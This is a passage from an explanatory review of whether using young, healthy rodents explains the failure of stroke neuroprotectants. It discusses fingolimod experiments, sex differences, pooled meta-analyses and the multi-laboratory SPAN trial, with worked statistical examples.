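|---|---|---|---|
| Age at stroke | 15–17 weeks | 71–73 weeks | About 20 weeks |
| Mice analysed (salt water / fingolimod) | 15 / 14 | 11 / 14 | 16 / 15 |
| Infarct size at 7 days | Larger with fingolimod | No clear difference | Smaller with fingolimod |
| Shrinkage of the damaged half of the brain | Less with fingolimod | More with fingolimod | No clear difference |
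| Walking across a wire grid | No clear difference | Better with fingolimod at day 7 | No clear difference |
| Use of the front paws against a wall | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the grid test, the researchers counted how often a mouse's paws missed the wire. Untreated aged mice got worse between the third and seventh days, while treated ones did not, and by the seventh day the treated mice did better (p = 0.017). The researchers had to put down three untreated aged mice because they had become so ill, but none of the treated ones. Removing the sickest untreated mice probably made that group look healthier, which would tend to hide a benefit of the drug.

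Still, the researchers did not correct for the table's 12 comparisons. If fingolimod did nothing, we would expect about 0.6 significant results by chance (12 × 0.05). There were five, which is hard to attribute to chance alone, but three favoured the drug and two went against it. Fingolimod enlarged infarcts in young mice, shrank them in mice with high blood fats and improved walking only in aged mice, and it is hard to see a pattern in these results. When the same laboratory gave young mice fingolimod for 5 or 10 days in a further experiment, with 16 mice per group, infarct size did not change, so the apparent harm to young mice looks doubtful. Diaz Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that their few positive findings may be false positives.

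The result in young mice matters more for the failure of stroke drugs in general. Of 18 earlier published studies, 15 had found a significant benefit from fingolimod, mostly in young, healthy animals. In this more careful experiment, the drug did not reliably help even that kind of animal. Only 6 of 17 earlier papers had reported that the researchers allocated treatments blind, and only a quarter had used groups larger than ten. For fingolimod, then, weak experiments may explain the disappointment better than the animals' age does. (SPAN, a six-laboratory randomised trial of stroke treatments in rodents, also tested fingolimod in several kinds of animal.)

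### Sex

Young female rodents usually have smaller infarcts than young males. Oestrogen, which protects cells from oxygen damage and reduces inflammation, seems to be a large part of the reason. Hoda and colleagues found that adult female mice had smaller infarcts than old females or females whose ovaries had been removed, and that those two groups did not differ. They also cite work in which the female advantage disappeared when the artery stayed shut, so it seems to depend on blood flow returning.

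Adding young female mice is therefore an imperfect answer to the shortage of females in stroke research, because they still have the protection of oestrogen. Most women who have a stroke are past the menopause, and *Exploring Sex-Related Differences in Microglia May Be a Game-Changer in Precision Medicine* links older women's greater vulnerability partly to the loss of that hormone.

Sex may also change a drug's effect, because brain cells seem to die differently in males and females. In male rodents, much of the damage involves PARP, an enzyme that helps repair DNA but, when overactive, can kill the cell. In females, enzymes called caspases seem to matter more. Drugs that block PARP have protected male mice but not females. SPAN tested one of these drugs, veliparib.

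Minocycline, which also blocks PARP, has given conflicting results. Hoda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers blocked the artery with a filament, and minocycline shrank infarcts in male mice but not in females whose ovaries had recently been removed. Hoda and colleagues blocked the artery with a clot and waited about 12 weeks after removing the ovaries, to imitate menopause better. In their experiment, minocycline reduced infarcts in adult females, old females and females without ovaries. In the last group, 13 of 26 untreated mice died, compared with 1 of 15 treated mice.

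Both results could be right. Minocycline also lowers levels of MMP-9, an enzyme that damages the blood–brain barrier, and Hoda and colleagues found this effect in both sexes. If a clot causes more of this damage than a filament does, the drug could help females in the clot model but not in the filament model. The sex difference would then be real but would depend on how the researchers caused the stroke.

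One small trial in patients fits the earlier result. According to *Minocycline and Magnesium As Neuroprotective Agents for Ischemic Stroke*, a minocycline trial with 60 participants found better scores in men but no improvement in women. If the trial had equal numbers of treated and untreated men and women, each of the four groups would have had only 15 people, and this difference between the sexes could easily have arisen by chance.

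### How far these animals resemble patients

Except for the obese, diabetic mice given exendin-4, each animal in the drug experiments above had one main condition. Many patients have several, and the conditions may interact. The animals also became ill quickly. The mice with high blood fats ate a fatty diet for 12 weeks and went back to normal food after the stroke, whereas a patient's arteries may have been hardening for decades. Ramiro and colleagues' diabetic mice had a mutation that makes them diabetic while still young, which is not how most people get the disease.

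The results could also be too pessimistic, because the hypertensive rats' blood pressure was untreated and a drug that fails in them might work in a patient whose blood pressure is under control.

The "aged" mice were often not very old. Diaz Diaz and colleagues' abstract gives their age as 18 months, but the mice were 71 to 73 weeks old (under 17 months). That is roughly equivalent to a 56-year-old person, much younger than the average patient in SAINT II. The researchers chose that age because older mice so often die after a stroke. If a drug's effect fades steadily with age, mice like these would show only part of the loss.

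Most of the mice were also close genetic relatives. Diaz Diaz, Hoda, Hang and Ramiro and their colleagues all used versions of one inbred strain, C57BL/6, to compare young and old mice. Inbreeding reduces variation, so a laboratory needs fewer animals, but the result is closer to a comparison of one individual at two ages than of young and old mice in general. Laboratories also keep animals in unusually clean conditions. Mice exposed to more germs have more immune cells that remember past infections, and Diaz Diaz and colleagues speculate that differences in housing or gut bacteria explain why fingolimod works in some laboratories and not in others. By the age of 70, people have been exposed to many germs, which could matter for any drug that acts on the immune system.

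The choice of dose can also be a problem, even in a well-run comparison. Diaz Diaz and colleagues took their doses from studies of young animals, and they warn that old or ill mice may absorb and clear the drug differently. A drug that fails in old mice at a dose chosen for young ones might have worked at a different dose. To rule that out, a laboratory would need to run a separate dose-finding experiment in each kind of animal before comparing them.

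## Pooled animal studies: how much healthy animals inflate the result

Single experiments show that age or disease can change the effect of one treatment in one kind of animal. A meta-analysis can show how much this matters across stroke research by averaging the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On average, treatments work less well in old and ill animals, mainly in those with hypertension, but the loss is too small to explain why almost every drug failed in patients.

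### Comparing animals that got the same treatment

In *Empirical Evidence of Bias in the Design of Experimental Stroke Studies*, Crossley, Sena and colleagues (2008) collected 13 meta-analyses of stroke treatments in animals to find out whether, across treatments, the design of an experiment changed how well a treatment seemed to work. Each meta-analysis covered one treatment or type of treatment, such as melatonin, cooling or alteplase. The researchers examined, among other features, whether the animals had a comorbidity, counting old age as one along with hypertension, diabetes and high blood sugar.

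For each meta-analysis, the researchers divided the studies into those with healthy animals and those with aged or ill ones, then calculated the average reduction in infarct volume for each group. The gap between the two averages is an estimate of how much healthy animals inflated the result for that treatment. They then averaged the gaps across treatments. They excluded three meta-analyses that had no studies of aged or ill animals, which left ten, with 13,639 animals.

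The final averaging step works like this. Take two invented drugs. Drug A shrinks infarcts by 40% in healthy animals and 20% in ill ones, a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 10. Drug B shrinks them by 30% and 25%, a gap of 5 points with a standard error of 5. The simplest method weights each gap by one over its squared standard error, so drug B counts four times as much as drug A:

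(1 × 20 + 4 × 5) ÷ 5 = 8 points

That method assumes that illness reduces every drug's benefit by the same amount. Crossley and colleagues used a random-effects model, which lets the true gap vary from drug to drug. If it varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the weights would be 1 ÷ (10² + 10²) for drug A and 1 ÷ (5² + 10²) for drug B. These weights are much closer to each other than the earlier ones, and the average rises to about 11 points. The model is more realistic, but it gives a wider margin of error.

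The real treatments shrank infarcts by an average of 11.5 percentage points more in healthy animals than in old or ill ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 21. Most treatments in the collection shrank infarcts by 30–40%, so they seemed to lose roughly a third of their effect in old or ill animals. Studies that did not report blinding the surgeon overstated effects by a similar amount.

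The main advantage of this method is that it compares animals that got the same treatment, or at least the same type. The delay before treatment and the time at which researchers measured the infarcts were also balanced, so neither explains the gap. But Crossley and colleagues examined one design feature at a time. If laboratories that used ill animals were also more likely to blind their surgeons, blinding would account for some of the 11.5 points.

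The result is also more fragile than one might expect from a sample of 13,639 animals. Only ten treatments contributed to the estimate of the gap, and probably only a small minority of the animals were aged or ill. The confidence interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, but Crossley and colleagues tested five design features, and a strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01.

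### Percentages and standard deviations

When Crossley and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different measure of effect, the result was no longer statistically significant. Their main measure, the normalised mean difference, divides the drop in average infarct volume by the controls' average, which gives the percentage reduction used so far. The alternative, the standardised mean difference, divides the same drop by the standard deviation within the groups.

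The two measures can disagree because ill animals often have larger strokes. For example, a drug might reduce the average infarct from 200 to 140 cubic millimetres in healthy rats and from 300 to 240 in hypertensive rats, with a standard deviation of 40 in both groups. The percentage reduction would be 30% in the healthy rats and 20% in the hypertensive ones, but the standardised difference would be 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) in both.

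The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If old rats had the same average infarct size as the healthy ones, with and without the drug, but a standard deviation of 60, the percentage reduction would still be 30% while the standardised difference would fall to 1.0. By the standardised difference, the drug would appear to work less well in old rats only because their infarcts vary more in size.

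On the standardised measure, the gap still favoured healthy animals over ill ones, by 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.51). This may not be much smaller than the percentage result. If the standard deviation is about 30% of the average infarct, a typical 35% reduction equals about 1.2 standard deviations, and the gap is about a sixth of that reduction. The second analysis is therefore better read as weak evidence that the gap is smaller, not as evidence that there is no gap.

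Crossley and colleagues preferred percentages for two reasons. Animal experiments are small, so they give poor estimates of the standard deviation. With eight rats in each group, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6 times the measured one. They also worried that careless experiments have noisier measurements, so a method that gave noisy experiments less weight might hide the biases they were looking for.

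These reasons are sensible, and percentages are also closer to what a drug developer wants to know. Still, the finding is not firmly established, because it depends on which of two reasonable measures is used. The paper's abstract and conclusions give only the percentage result.

### A larger pool, with the treatments mixed together

McCann and Lawrence used a simpler method on a larger collection. They pooled all 1,866 infarct comparisons, whatever the treatment, and tested whether the average reduction differed between healthy animals and aged or ill ones.

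| Animals | Comparisons | Average reduction in infarct volume | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,703 | 31.3% | 30.1% to 32.6% |
| Aged or ill, all kinds | 163 | 25.2% | 20.7% to 29.8% |
| Hypertensive | 126 | 22.3% | 17.3% to 27.3% |
| Diabetic or high blood sugar | 20 | Apparently larger than in healthy animals | |

The gap between healthy animals and all the aged or ill ones is 6.1 percentage points. As a share of the effect in healthy animals, that is:

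6.1 ÷ 31.3 = 19%, or about a fifth

A rough calculation from the published intervals gives the gap a margin of error of about 5 points either way. That range overlaps with Crossley and colleagues' range, so the two estimates do not conflict. For hypertensive animals alone, the gap is 9 points, or 29% of the effect in healthy animals.

Treatments still worked in the aged and ill animals. Even the lower end of the interval for hypertensive animals is a 17% reduction. If 77% of a group had hypertension, as in SAINT II, these averages would give a reduction of about 24% (0.77 × 22.3% + 0.23 × 31.3%). A developer who had tested only healthy animals would have expected 31%.

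The table has very little evidence about age, even though people usually cite age first when they explain the failures. Only 17 comparisons used aged animals or animals with infections, compared with 126 in hypertensive animals and 20 in diabetic ones. The loss also seems to come almost entirely from hypertension. If we ignore the weighting, the 37 comparisons in other aged or ill animals must have averaged about 35% to bring the overall figure up to 25.2%. That is no worse than in healthy animals, though 37 comparisons are too few to show that old age and diabetes don't reduce the drugs' effect.

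A more serious problem is that the healthy and ill animals did not get the same mix of treatments. Treatments differ greatly in strength. Among the aged and ill animals, cooling shrank infarcts by 46.9%, almost twice the average for that group. Suppose cooling reduces infarcts by 45% in every animal and some weak drug reduces them by 15% in every animal. If half the healthy animals and a quarter of the hypertensive ones got cooling, the averages would be:

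- healthy: 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%
- hypertensive: 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 15% = 22.5%

Hypertension would appear to reduce the treatments' benefit by 7.5 points when it had no effect. A different mix of treatments could hide a real reduction. Crossley and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing animals within each treatment, but McCann and Lawrence's overall figures are still subject to it.

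*Hypertension and experimental stroke therapies* (O'Collins, Donnan and colleagues, 2013) pooled 3,288 experiments on 502 treatments. Only 58 of the treatments had been tried in animals both with and without hypertension, so the mix of treatments differed between the two groups. Treatments again worked less well in hypertensive animals on average, especially when the infarcts were large. But cooling worked better in hypertensive animals, while alteplase and anaesthetics worked better in animals with normal blood pressure.

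An average loss of a fifth or a third may therefore describe few drugs. Some may lose none of their effect in hypertensive animals and others nearly all of it. McCann and Lawrence mention that NXY-059, the SAINT drug, had little or no effect in hypertensive animals. The average matters much less to a company deciding whether to pay for a human trial than whether its own drug loses nearly all its effect in such animals.

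### How much of the failure this could explain

Whether a loss of this size matters depends on how far results fall between animals and patients. Schmidt-Pogoda, Bonberg and colleagues (2020), in *Why Most Acute Stroke Studies Are Positive in Animals*, started from 50 phase 3 trials, the large trials that decide whether a treatment works, and then found the earlier human trials and animal experiments on the same treatments. In the last column of the table, 1.00 means that the treatment made no difference, and lower numbers mean a benefit.

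| | Studies | Subjects | Share with a positive result | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | 209 | More than 7,141 | 69% | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.83) |
| Early human trials | 75 | 12,391 | 32% | 0.87 (0.71 to 1.06) |
| Phase 3 trials | 50 | 46,008 | 6% | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.06) |

On this scale, the animals improved by 24% and the phase 3 patients did not improve. If a fifth to a third of a treatment's measured effect comes from using healthy animals, correcting for that would reduce the 24% to between 16% and 19%. The average effect would move from 0.76 to between 0.81 and 0.84, which leaves most of the gap to 1.00, or no effect, unexplained. Even the upper end of Crossley and colleagues' interval, a loss of 21 points from a typical 35% reduction, would proportionally move the average only to about 0.90.

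This calculation is crude because the outcomes differ, so a 24% benefit in animals is not equivalent to a 24% benefit in patients. Some of the animals in the 209 experiments may also have been old or ill already, which would leave less to correct.

Another way to estimate the effect of using healthy animals is to count trials. Researchers commonly enrol enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect. If they expected the full benefit seen in healthy animals but the true benefit was a fifth smaller, each trial's chance of a positive result would fall from 80% to about 61%. If the true benefit was a third smaller, the chance would be about 46%. If all 50 treatments had worked in patients with benefits reduced by these amounts, between 23 and 31 of the 50 trials would have been positive, but only three were.

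The mismatch would still leave most of the failures unexplained if the loss fell on only a few drugs. If hypertension abolished the effect of 29% of drugs and left the others untouched, the average loss would match McCann and Lawrence's figure for hypertensive animals, but the other 71% would still work in hypertensive patients.

The early human trials also weaken the explanation that the drugs failed because the animals were young and healthy. About half of the fall in benefit, from 0.87 to 1.00, comes between early trials and phase 3 trials. Both enrolled stroke patients, so the choice of animals cannot explain that part of the fall. The confidence interval for the early trials is wide, so "about half" could be badly off. But something else must account for a large part of the failure, and publication bias and low statistical power are likely candidates.

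### Why the true loss could be larger or smaller

The best reason to think that these estimates are too low is that many patients have several conditions at once. van der Worp and colleagues report that up to 75% of patients with acute stroke have hypertension and up to 68% have high blood sugar. At those rates, at least 43% must have both (75 + 68 − 100). If old age, hypertension and high blood sugar each removed 29% of a drug's effect, and the losses multiplied, a 31% reduction in a healthy animal would become:

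31% × 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 11%

The pooled data don't support a benefit that small, though it is possible. The few comparisons in diabetic animals suggest the opposite, and McCann and Lawrence give no separate estimate for animals with several conditions. If the benefit were that small, a trial could easily miss it, and the mismatch could then explain a great deal.

The estimates are also based on infarct volume. A drug might save as much tissue in an old animal as in a young one but improve its movement less, if the old brain makes poorer use of the surviving tissue. Crossley and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with tests of function, but they had few usable results and the confidence intervals were too wide to be informative.

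Other problems could make the estimates too high. Laboratories usually try a drug in healthy animals first, as STAIR recommends, and move on to old or ill ones only if the drug looks good. Some drugs look good partly by luck, and their next result will tend to be less impressive in any animals. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from testing the drug a second time.

Deaths among untreated ill animals could also make a drug look less effective than it is, as they may have done in the fingolimod experiment. Crossley and colleagues wanted to examine excluded animals, but too few papers reported them.

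The pooled studies are also not fully independent. McCann and Lawrence took their data from the database of CAMARADES, an international group that pools animal studies, and some of Crossley and colleagues' 13 meta-analyses came from the same group. Malcolm Macleod co-wrote both Crossley and colleagues' paper and the hypertension review by O'Collins and colleagues. Many of the same experiments probably appear in all three. All three found that treatments work less well in ill animals, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding from three separate sets of experiments would be.

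### Reviews still under way

The Berlin Institute of Health's *StrokeCoMorb* project should give better estimates. It is a set of systematic reviews on ageing, on hypertension, and on diabetes, obesity and related conditions. The researchers look separately at whether each condition makes a stroke worse and whether it changes a treatment's effect. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder for them to choose a measure after seeing which one gives a significant result. The project's page lists the protocols but no results.

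Sex has had even less attention, since neither Crossley and colleagues nor McCann and Lawrence tested whether treatments work differently in males and females. Vojvodic, Rackoll and colleagues in Berlin have begun a review of experiments that used both sexes. They found 4,896 records and selected 1,396 for full reading, but their conference abstract, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of sex on stroke outcomes* (2024), gives no findings.

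New reviews of single drugs will help only if they include studies in aged or ill animals, and recent ones have few or none.

Another project, the Berlin Institute of Health's *INFORM-Stroke*, is meant to test how far to trust pooled animal studies. Its researchers plan to review the earlier experiments on each of the six treatments in SPAN and compare the pooled results with SPAN's own. They will rerun each meta-analysis with many combinations of reasonable analytical choices to see how often the result depends on them. Because SPAN recorded what happened to every animal, they can also estimate how many deaths the earlier papers left out and how much those deaths change a drug's apparent effect.

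## The SPAN trial: the same treatments in young, ageing, obese and hypertensive animals

One laboratory can rarely afford enough young, old and ill animals to compare a drug's effect in each. The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), which the US National Institutes of Health fund, has come closest to making that comparison. In its first trial, six American laboratories tested six treatments in 2,615 mice and rats, with equal numbers of males and females:

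- uric acid, which neutralises harmful oxygen compounds
- fasudil, which blocks an enzyme called rho-kinase
- veliparib, which blocks the enzyme PARP
- fingolimod, the multiple sclerosis drug
- tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the receptor for interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal
- remote ischaemic conditioning, a procedure that briefly cuts off blood flow to a limb in the hope of protecting the brain

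The trial's main paper, *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates* (2023), presents these as treatments to combine with thrombectomy. So surgeons blocked the middle cerebral artery with a filament for 60 minutes and then reopened it. Drug treatment began five minutes before the artery was reopened.

*Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions against bias. A coordinating centre, which did no surgery, assigned the treatments at random and shipped the drugs in identical vials. The limb procedure was the only treatment that could not be disguised. Each laboratory filmed its animals' behaviour, and raters at other laboratories scored the films without knowing which treatment each animal had received.

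The trial had four stages. After each of the first three, the network compared every treatment's results with limits it had set in advance, and stopped testing any treatment that looked futile. It dropped none after stage 1, three after stage 2 and two after stage 3, which left only uric acid.

The network originally planned to use young, healthy mice in all four stages, even though STAIR had recommended aged and ill animals ten years earlier. After stage 1, its steering committee voted to add three groups to stages 2 and 3: ageing mice, obese mice with high blood sugar, and rats bred to develop hypertension. It also voted to add healthy young rats to stage 4. The ageing mice were 15 to 17 months old, but the obese mice and hypertensive rats were only about 16 weeks old, so no group was both old and ill.

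### How to read a result of 0.56

SPAN's main outcome was a turning test about 30 days after the stroke. A healthy rodent that walks into a corner turns left about as often as right, but after a stroke on one side of the brain it turns mostly one way. SPAN reported the result as the probability that a treated animal does better than a control.

Suppose three treated mice turn to their preferred side 6, 8 and 9 times out of ten, and three controls do so 7, 9 and 10 times. Fewer is better. Pairing each treated mouse with each control gives nine pairs. The treated mouse does better in six of them and ties in one, and a tie counts as half:

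(6 + ½) ÷ 9 = 0.72

A drug with no effect would score 0.5 on average, and a drug that made every treated animal better than every control would score 1.

On this scale, 0.56 is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Published experiments typically report a 35% reduction in infarct volume, which equals about 1.2 standard deviations, or a probability of about 0.80. The comparison is rough because turning and infarct volume are only loosely linked, but SPAN's one success was much weaker than the typical published result.

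### Results by treatment and kind of animal

The table shows how the treatments affected results on the turning test. The uric acid results come from *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025), and the fasudil results from *Multicenter SPAN Trial of Fasudil in Ischemic Stroke* (2025). *Multicenter Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network Analysis of Cardiovascular Risk Factor Subgroups* (Koehler, Bedirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on veliparib, and *Fingolimod as a Potential Cerebroprotectant Results From the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network* (Boisserand, Herman and colleagues, 2025) reports on fingolimod.

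The tocilizumab row is less reliable because it comes from *new drug shows promise for stroke recovery in older adults*, an unsigned summary for lay readers on GoodHealth Blog. The paper it summarises seems to be *Evaluating Tocilizumab in Ischemic Stroke*, by Chauhan, Lee and colleagues.

| Treatment | Overall | Young mice | Ageing mice | Obese mice | Hypertensive rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
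| Uric acid | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.60) | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Fasudil | 0.57 in mice (p = 0.022) | – | Apparently stronger | – | No benefit |
| Veliparib | Futile | No benefit | Better (p = 0.03) | No benefit | No benefit |
| Fingolimod | No benefit | – | Better in females | Worse at day 7 | – |
| Tocilizumab | No benefit in mice | No benefit | Slightly better | – | Better, mainly in males |
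| Limb procedure | Dropped | – | – | – | – |

A dash means the published summary gives no separate result for that group. SPAN's researchers do not seem to have published any breakdown for the limb procedure. A separate trial in seven laboratories, *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, tested the procedure in 164 rodents. After 48 hours, 55% of treated animals had good function, against 36% of controls. SPAN measured its main outcome a month after the stroke, so both results could be right if the benefit fades.

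"Similar" in the uric acid row means that the researchers tested whether the effect varied with sex, age or disease and found no sign that it did. This is weaker evidence than showing a benefit in each kind of animal. The analysis covered 687 animals, and an estimate from a fifth of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09. If the estimate for ageing mice were 0.56, for example, the range would be 0.47 to 0.65, which includes 0.5, the value for no effect.

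### What young mice might have missed

The usual explanation for failed stroke drugs predicts that a drug will work in young, healthy animals but fail in old or ill ones. The results for fasudil in hypertensive rats fit that prediction. The results in ageing mice mostly point the other way, since veliparib did not help young mice but seemed to help ageing ones, and fasudil seemed to help ageing mice most.

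If these differences are real, tests in young animals can hide a drug's benefit as well as exaggerate it. A laboratory that followed STAIR's order and started with young, healthy males would have abandoned veliparib before testing it in old mice. Koehler and colleagues want more research on PARP blockers in aged animals for this reason, and because most strokes happen to older people.

SPAN's own rule for dropping treatments could also discard such a drug, because it pooled all the animals. Suppose a drug has no effect in most animals but scores 0.65 in ageing mice, and ageing mice make up a fifth of the total. The pooled result would be about:

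0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

That could easily look futile, even though 0.65 would be a larger effect than any treatment's overall result in SPAN. To find drugs for old patients, a network would have to decide in advance to judge each drug separately in ageing animals, and use enough of those animals to do so.

### Why the differences may not be real

A statistically significant benefit in one kind of animal but not in another does not show that the drug's effect differs between them. Fasudil's p-value in mice implies a range of roughly 0.51 to 0.63, centred on 0.57. Suppose the result in hypertensive rats was 0.50, with a margin of 0.10 because there were fewer of them. The difference would be 0.07, give or take about 0.12, so the results would not show that fasudil works differently in the two groups. The claim that veliparib helps only ageing mice has the same weakness, because it also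 relies on separate tests in each kind of animal.

The comparison of fasudil in mice and rats is also confounded, because no rat with normal blood pressure received the drug in SPAN. The only rats in stages 2 and 3 were hypertensive, and healthy young rats joined in stage 4, when uric acid was the only treatment still being tested. Fasudil may not work in hypertensive animals, but it may equally not work in rats, or rats may have needed a different dose.

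Koehler and colleagues also made many comparisons. For veliparib alone, they used two behaviour tests on two days each in four kinds of animal, which gave 16 results. Four were significant, all in ageing mice, while chance alone would produce about 0.8 significant results in 16 (16 × 0.05). But the four results come from the same mice, so they count for much less than four independent findings. If one group of treated mice happened to have milder strokes, that group would probably do better on both tests on both days.

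The main outcome, the turning test at 30 days, had a p-value of 0.03, but a strict correction for four kinds of animal would lower the threshold to 0.0125. Two of the other three results would pass that threshold, including the 30-day walking test (p = 0.008). None of the four would pass a correction for all 16 results, though that correction is too strict when the results are so closely related. The veliparib finding justifies another experiment, but it is not strong evidence of a benefit.

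#### The same controls in several comparisons

Several treatments seem to have done best in ageing mice, though they act on the brain in different ways. Old brains may be easier to protect, but the pattern could also come from shared controls. The fasudil and veliparib analyses each compared the drug with 344 control animals, apparently the same ones. Sharing controls is efficient and normal in a trial of this kind, but if the ageing controls happened to do unusually badly, every drug compared with them would look good in ageing mice because of the same chance result.

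Tocilizumab is an antibody against the human interleukin-6 receptor. *Tocilizumab does not block interleukin-6 (IL-6) signaling in murine cells* (Lokau, Kleinegger and colleagues, 2020) reports that it does not work on the mouse receptor, and cites the drug's official assessments, according to which it cannot bind the rat receptor either. A drug that cannot bind its target should have no effect in mice or rats, but GoodHealth Blog reports benefits in ageing mice and hypertensive rats. If Lokau and colleagues are right, those benefits are probably false positives, and some of the other differences between kinds of animal could easily be too.

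That question is still open. *Peripheral inhibition of IL-6 signaling with tocilizumab improves stroke outcomes* (Hudobenko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by a group that includes several SPAN researchers, reports that tocilizumab helped mice aged 18 to 20 months, but that males and females needed different doses. Whatever the answer, tocilizumab's failure in SPAN's young mice is weak evidence about the effect of age, because the drug may have had nothing to act on.

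Other researchers could check the idea about shared controls using the network's data, which include the turning-test results and are published as *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial to assess treatment candidates for acute ischemic stroke*. They could see how the ageing controls did and test directly whether each drug's effect differed between kinds of animal.

#### Deaths among the ageing mice

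More than half of the ageing mice died, although Lamb and colleagues say the laboratories tried careful anaesthesia, extra fluids, strict temperature control and less handling. Stages 2 and 3 together included just over 340 ageing mice. If these were split evenly between six treatments and one control group, each group would have had about 49 mice, with fewer than 25 still alive for the final test. The trial's most interesting results therefore depend on small groups of survivors.

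Survival was similar with and without veliparib. That makes it less likely that deaths created the drug's apparent benefit, though a drug can change which mice die without changing how many. Animals given uric acid were more likely to survive. If this kept some badly injured animals alive to take the turning test, their scores would have made the drug look less effective than it was.

Lamb and colleagues point out that old patients die of stroke far less often than these mice did, and they doubt that ageing mice are practical for future trials. STAIR's advice to use aged animals depends on their resembling aged patients more closely than young animals do. Their blood vessels and immune systems probably do, but an operation that kills half the animals is a poor model of a typical stroke in a 70-year-old.

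#### Better turning, but no smaller lesions

The brain scans are another reason for caution. Neither uric acid nor veliparib changed the size of the damaged area much, and fingolimod didn't reduce it.

Poor measurement is an unlikely explanation. Lynch, Cabeen and colleagues (2026) found in *A robust and reproducible automated MRI pipeline for quantifying tissue outcomes* that the network's automated measurements agreed closely with experts' tracings (a correlation of 0.96). Missing scans are a bigger concern. Of the 1,772 mice, 82% had a scan on day 2 but only 60% had another on day 30, so the later scans leave out many mice, probably including most of those with the worst strokes. The early scans, which are more complete, show no difference for uric acid.

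A drug could still help an animal recover without saving much tissue, for example by improving how the surviving parts of the brain work, but neuroprotectants are supposed to save tissue. The small benefit on the turning test could also have been luck. SPAN's researchers seem to have become more confident over time. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that uric acid had shown no benefit on secondary outcomes and that the investigators wanted more animal studies before any human trial, although doctors had already tried the drug in stroke patients. The 2025 analysis reports better survival (p = 0.011) and better turning at day 7 (p = 0.035), and recommends further human trials. Both p-values come from a long list of secondary outcomes, so they add only a little to the case for uric acid.

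#### Fingolimod, tested twice

Diaz Diaz and colleagues had earlier tested fingolimod independently of SPAN. Both experiments found no reliable benefit overall and some improvement in older mice, which at first looks like a replication.

The details of the two experiments do not match. Diaz Diaz and colleagues used only males, and their treated aged mice walked better but lost more tissue from the damaged half of the brain. In SPAN, treated ageing females did better on the turning test, while treated ageing males lost less tissue. The experiments used different surgery and tests, which could explain some of these differences. We would also expect such differences if the drug did nothing and each team had picked out different chance results.

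### Did the old and ill animals expose the weaker treatments?

The network dropped no treatments after stage 1, which used only young mice, and dropped three after stage 2, the first to include old and ill animals. This order may give the impression that the results in old and ill animals led the network to drop them.

But by then each treatment had also been tested in many more animals, and more data make it easier to tell a useless treatment from a slightly useful one. Doubling the number of animals shrinks the margin of error by about 30%. A treatment whose result was 0.51, give or take 0.10, after stage 1 might still be worth pursuing, but it looks much less promising if the margin shrinks to 0.07 and the result stays the same. The network might have dropped the same three treatments if it had kept to its first plan of using young mice throughout.

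Veliparib supports this reading, since it failed in young mice as well. So does fingolimod, which had helped animals in most earlier published studies but did not improve outcomes overall in SPAN. For both drugs, much of the expected benefit was already missing in young, healthy animals. Bias, small samples and selective publication can explain why a drug that looked good in one laboratory's young mice does nothing in young mice at six laboratories, but the mismatch between young animals and old patients can't.

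### Males and females

*Exploring Sex Differences in Stroke Outcomes* (Chauhan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared males and females among 665 SPAN control animals, which had received only saline. Male and female mice, whether young, obese or ageing, had similar infarcts on day 2, similar loss of tissue on day 30 and similar results on the turning test at both times. Young rats showed no sex difference either. The only difference was in hypertensive rats, where females did worse than males on the turning test at day 30. That is one significant result among many comparisons, so it needs repeating.

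This conflicts with the smaller experiments in which young females had smaller infarcts than young males. The female advantage is supposed to appear when the artery is reopened, and SPAN's surgeons did reopen it. Chauhan, Lee and colleagues note that the earlier findings often came from single laboratories using few animals.

The analysis could have missed modest differences. With five kinds of animal and two sexes, there were on average about 66 animals in each group. By the rule of thumb used earlier for sample size, a comparison of two such groups can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation:

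√(16 ÷ 66) = 0.49

Deaths would have reduced the numbers further, especially among ageing mice. A large female advantage in young mice is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

SPAN also gives little support to earlier claims that sex changes a drug's effect. Single-laboratory experiments had suggested that PARP blockers protect males but not females. In SPAN, the PARP blocker veliparib failed in young mice, and its apparent benefit in ageing mice did not depend on sex. Uric acid seemed to work about equally well in both sexes. Fingolimod and tocilizumab each seemed to help one sex in one kind of animal, but one drug helped females and the other helped males, which is hard to explain by a general difference between the sexes.

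SPAN used only one way of causing a stroke, so none of this shows that laboratories can go back to using only males. In the minocycline experiments, the difference between the sexes seemed to depend on whether researchers used a filament or a clot. *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke* describes an attempt to run a clot-based model in several laboratories, which would allow a better test.

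### The second trial

SPAN's second trial included old and ill animals from the start. According to Lyden and colleagues, its first stage enrolled 774 animals, divided almost equally between young mice, obese mice, ageing mice and hypertensive rats. The main outcome was a set of movement and sensation tests, which replaced the turning test. Laboratories gave the right treatment to over 99% of animals but kept to the planned dose times for only 61%, which could have reduced the effect of a drug whose timing matters.

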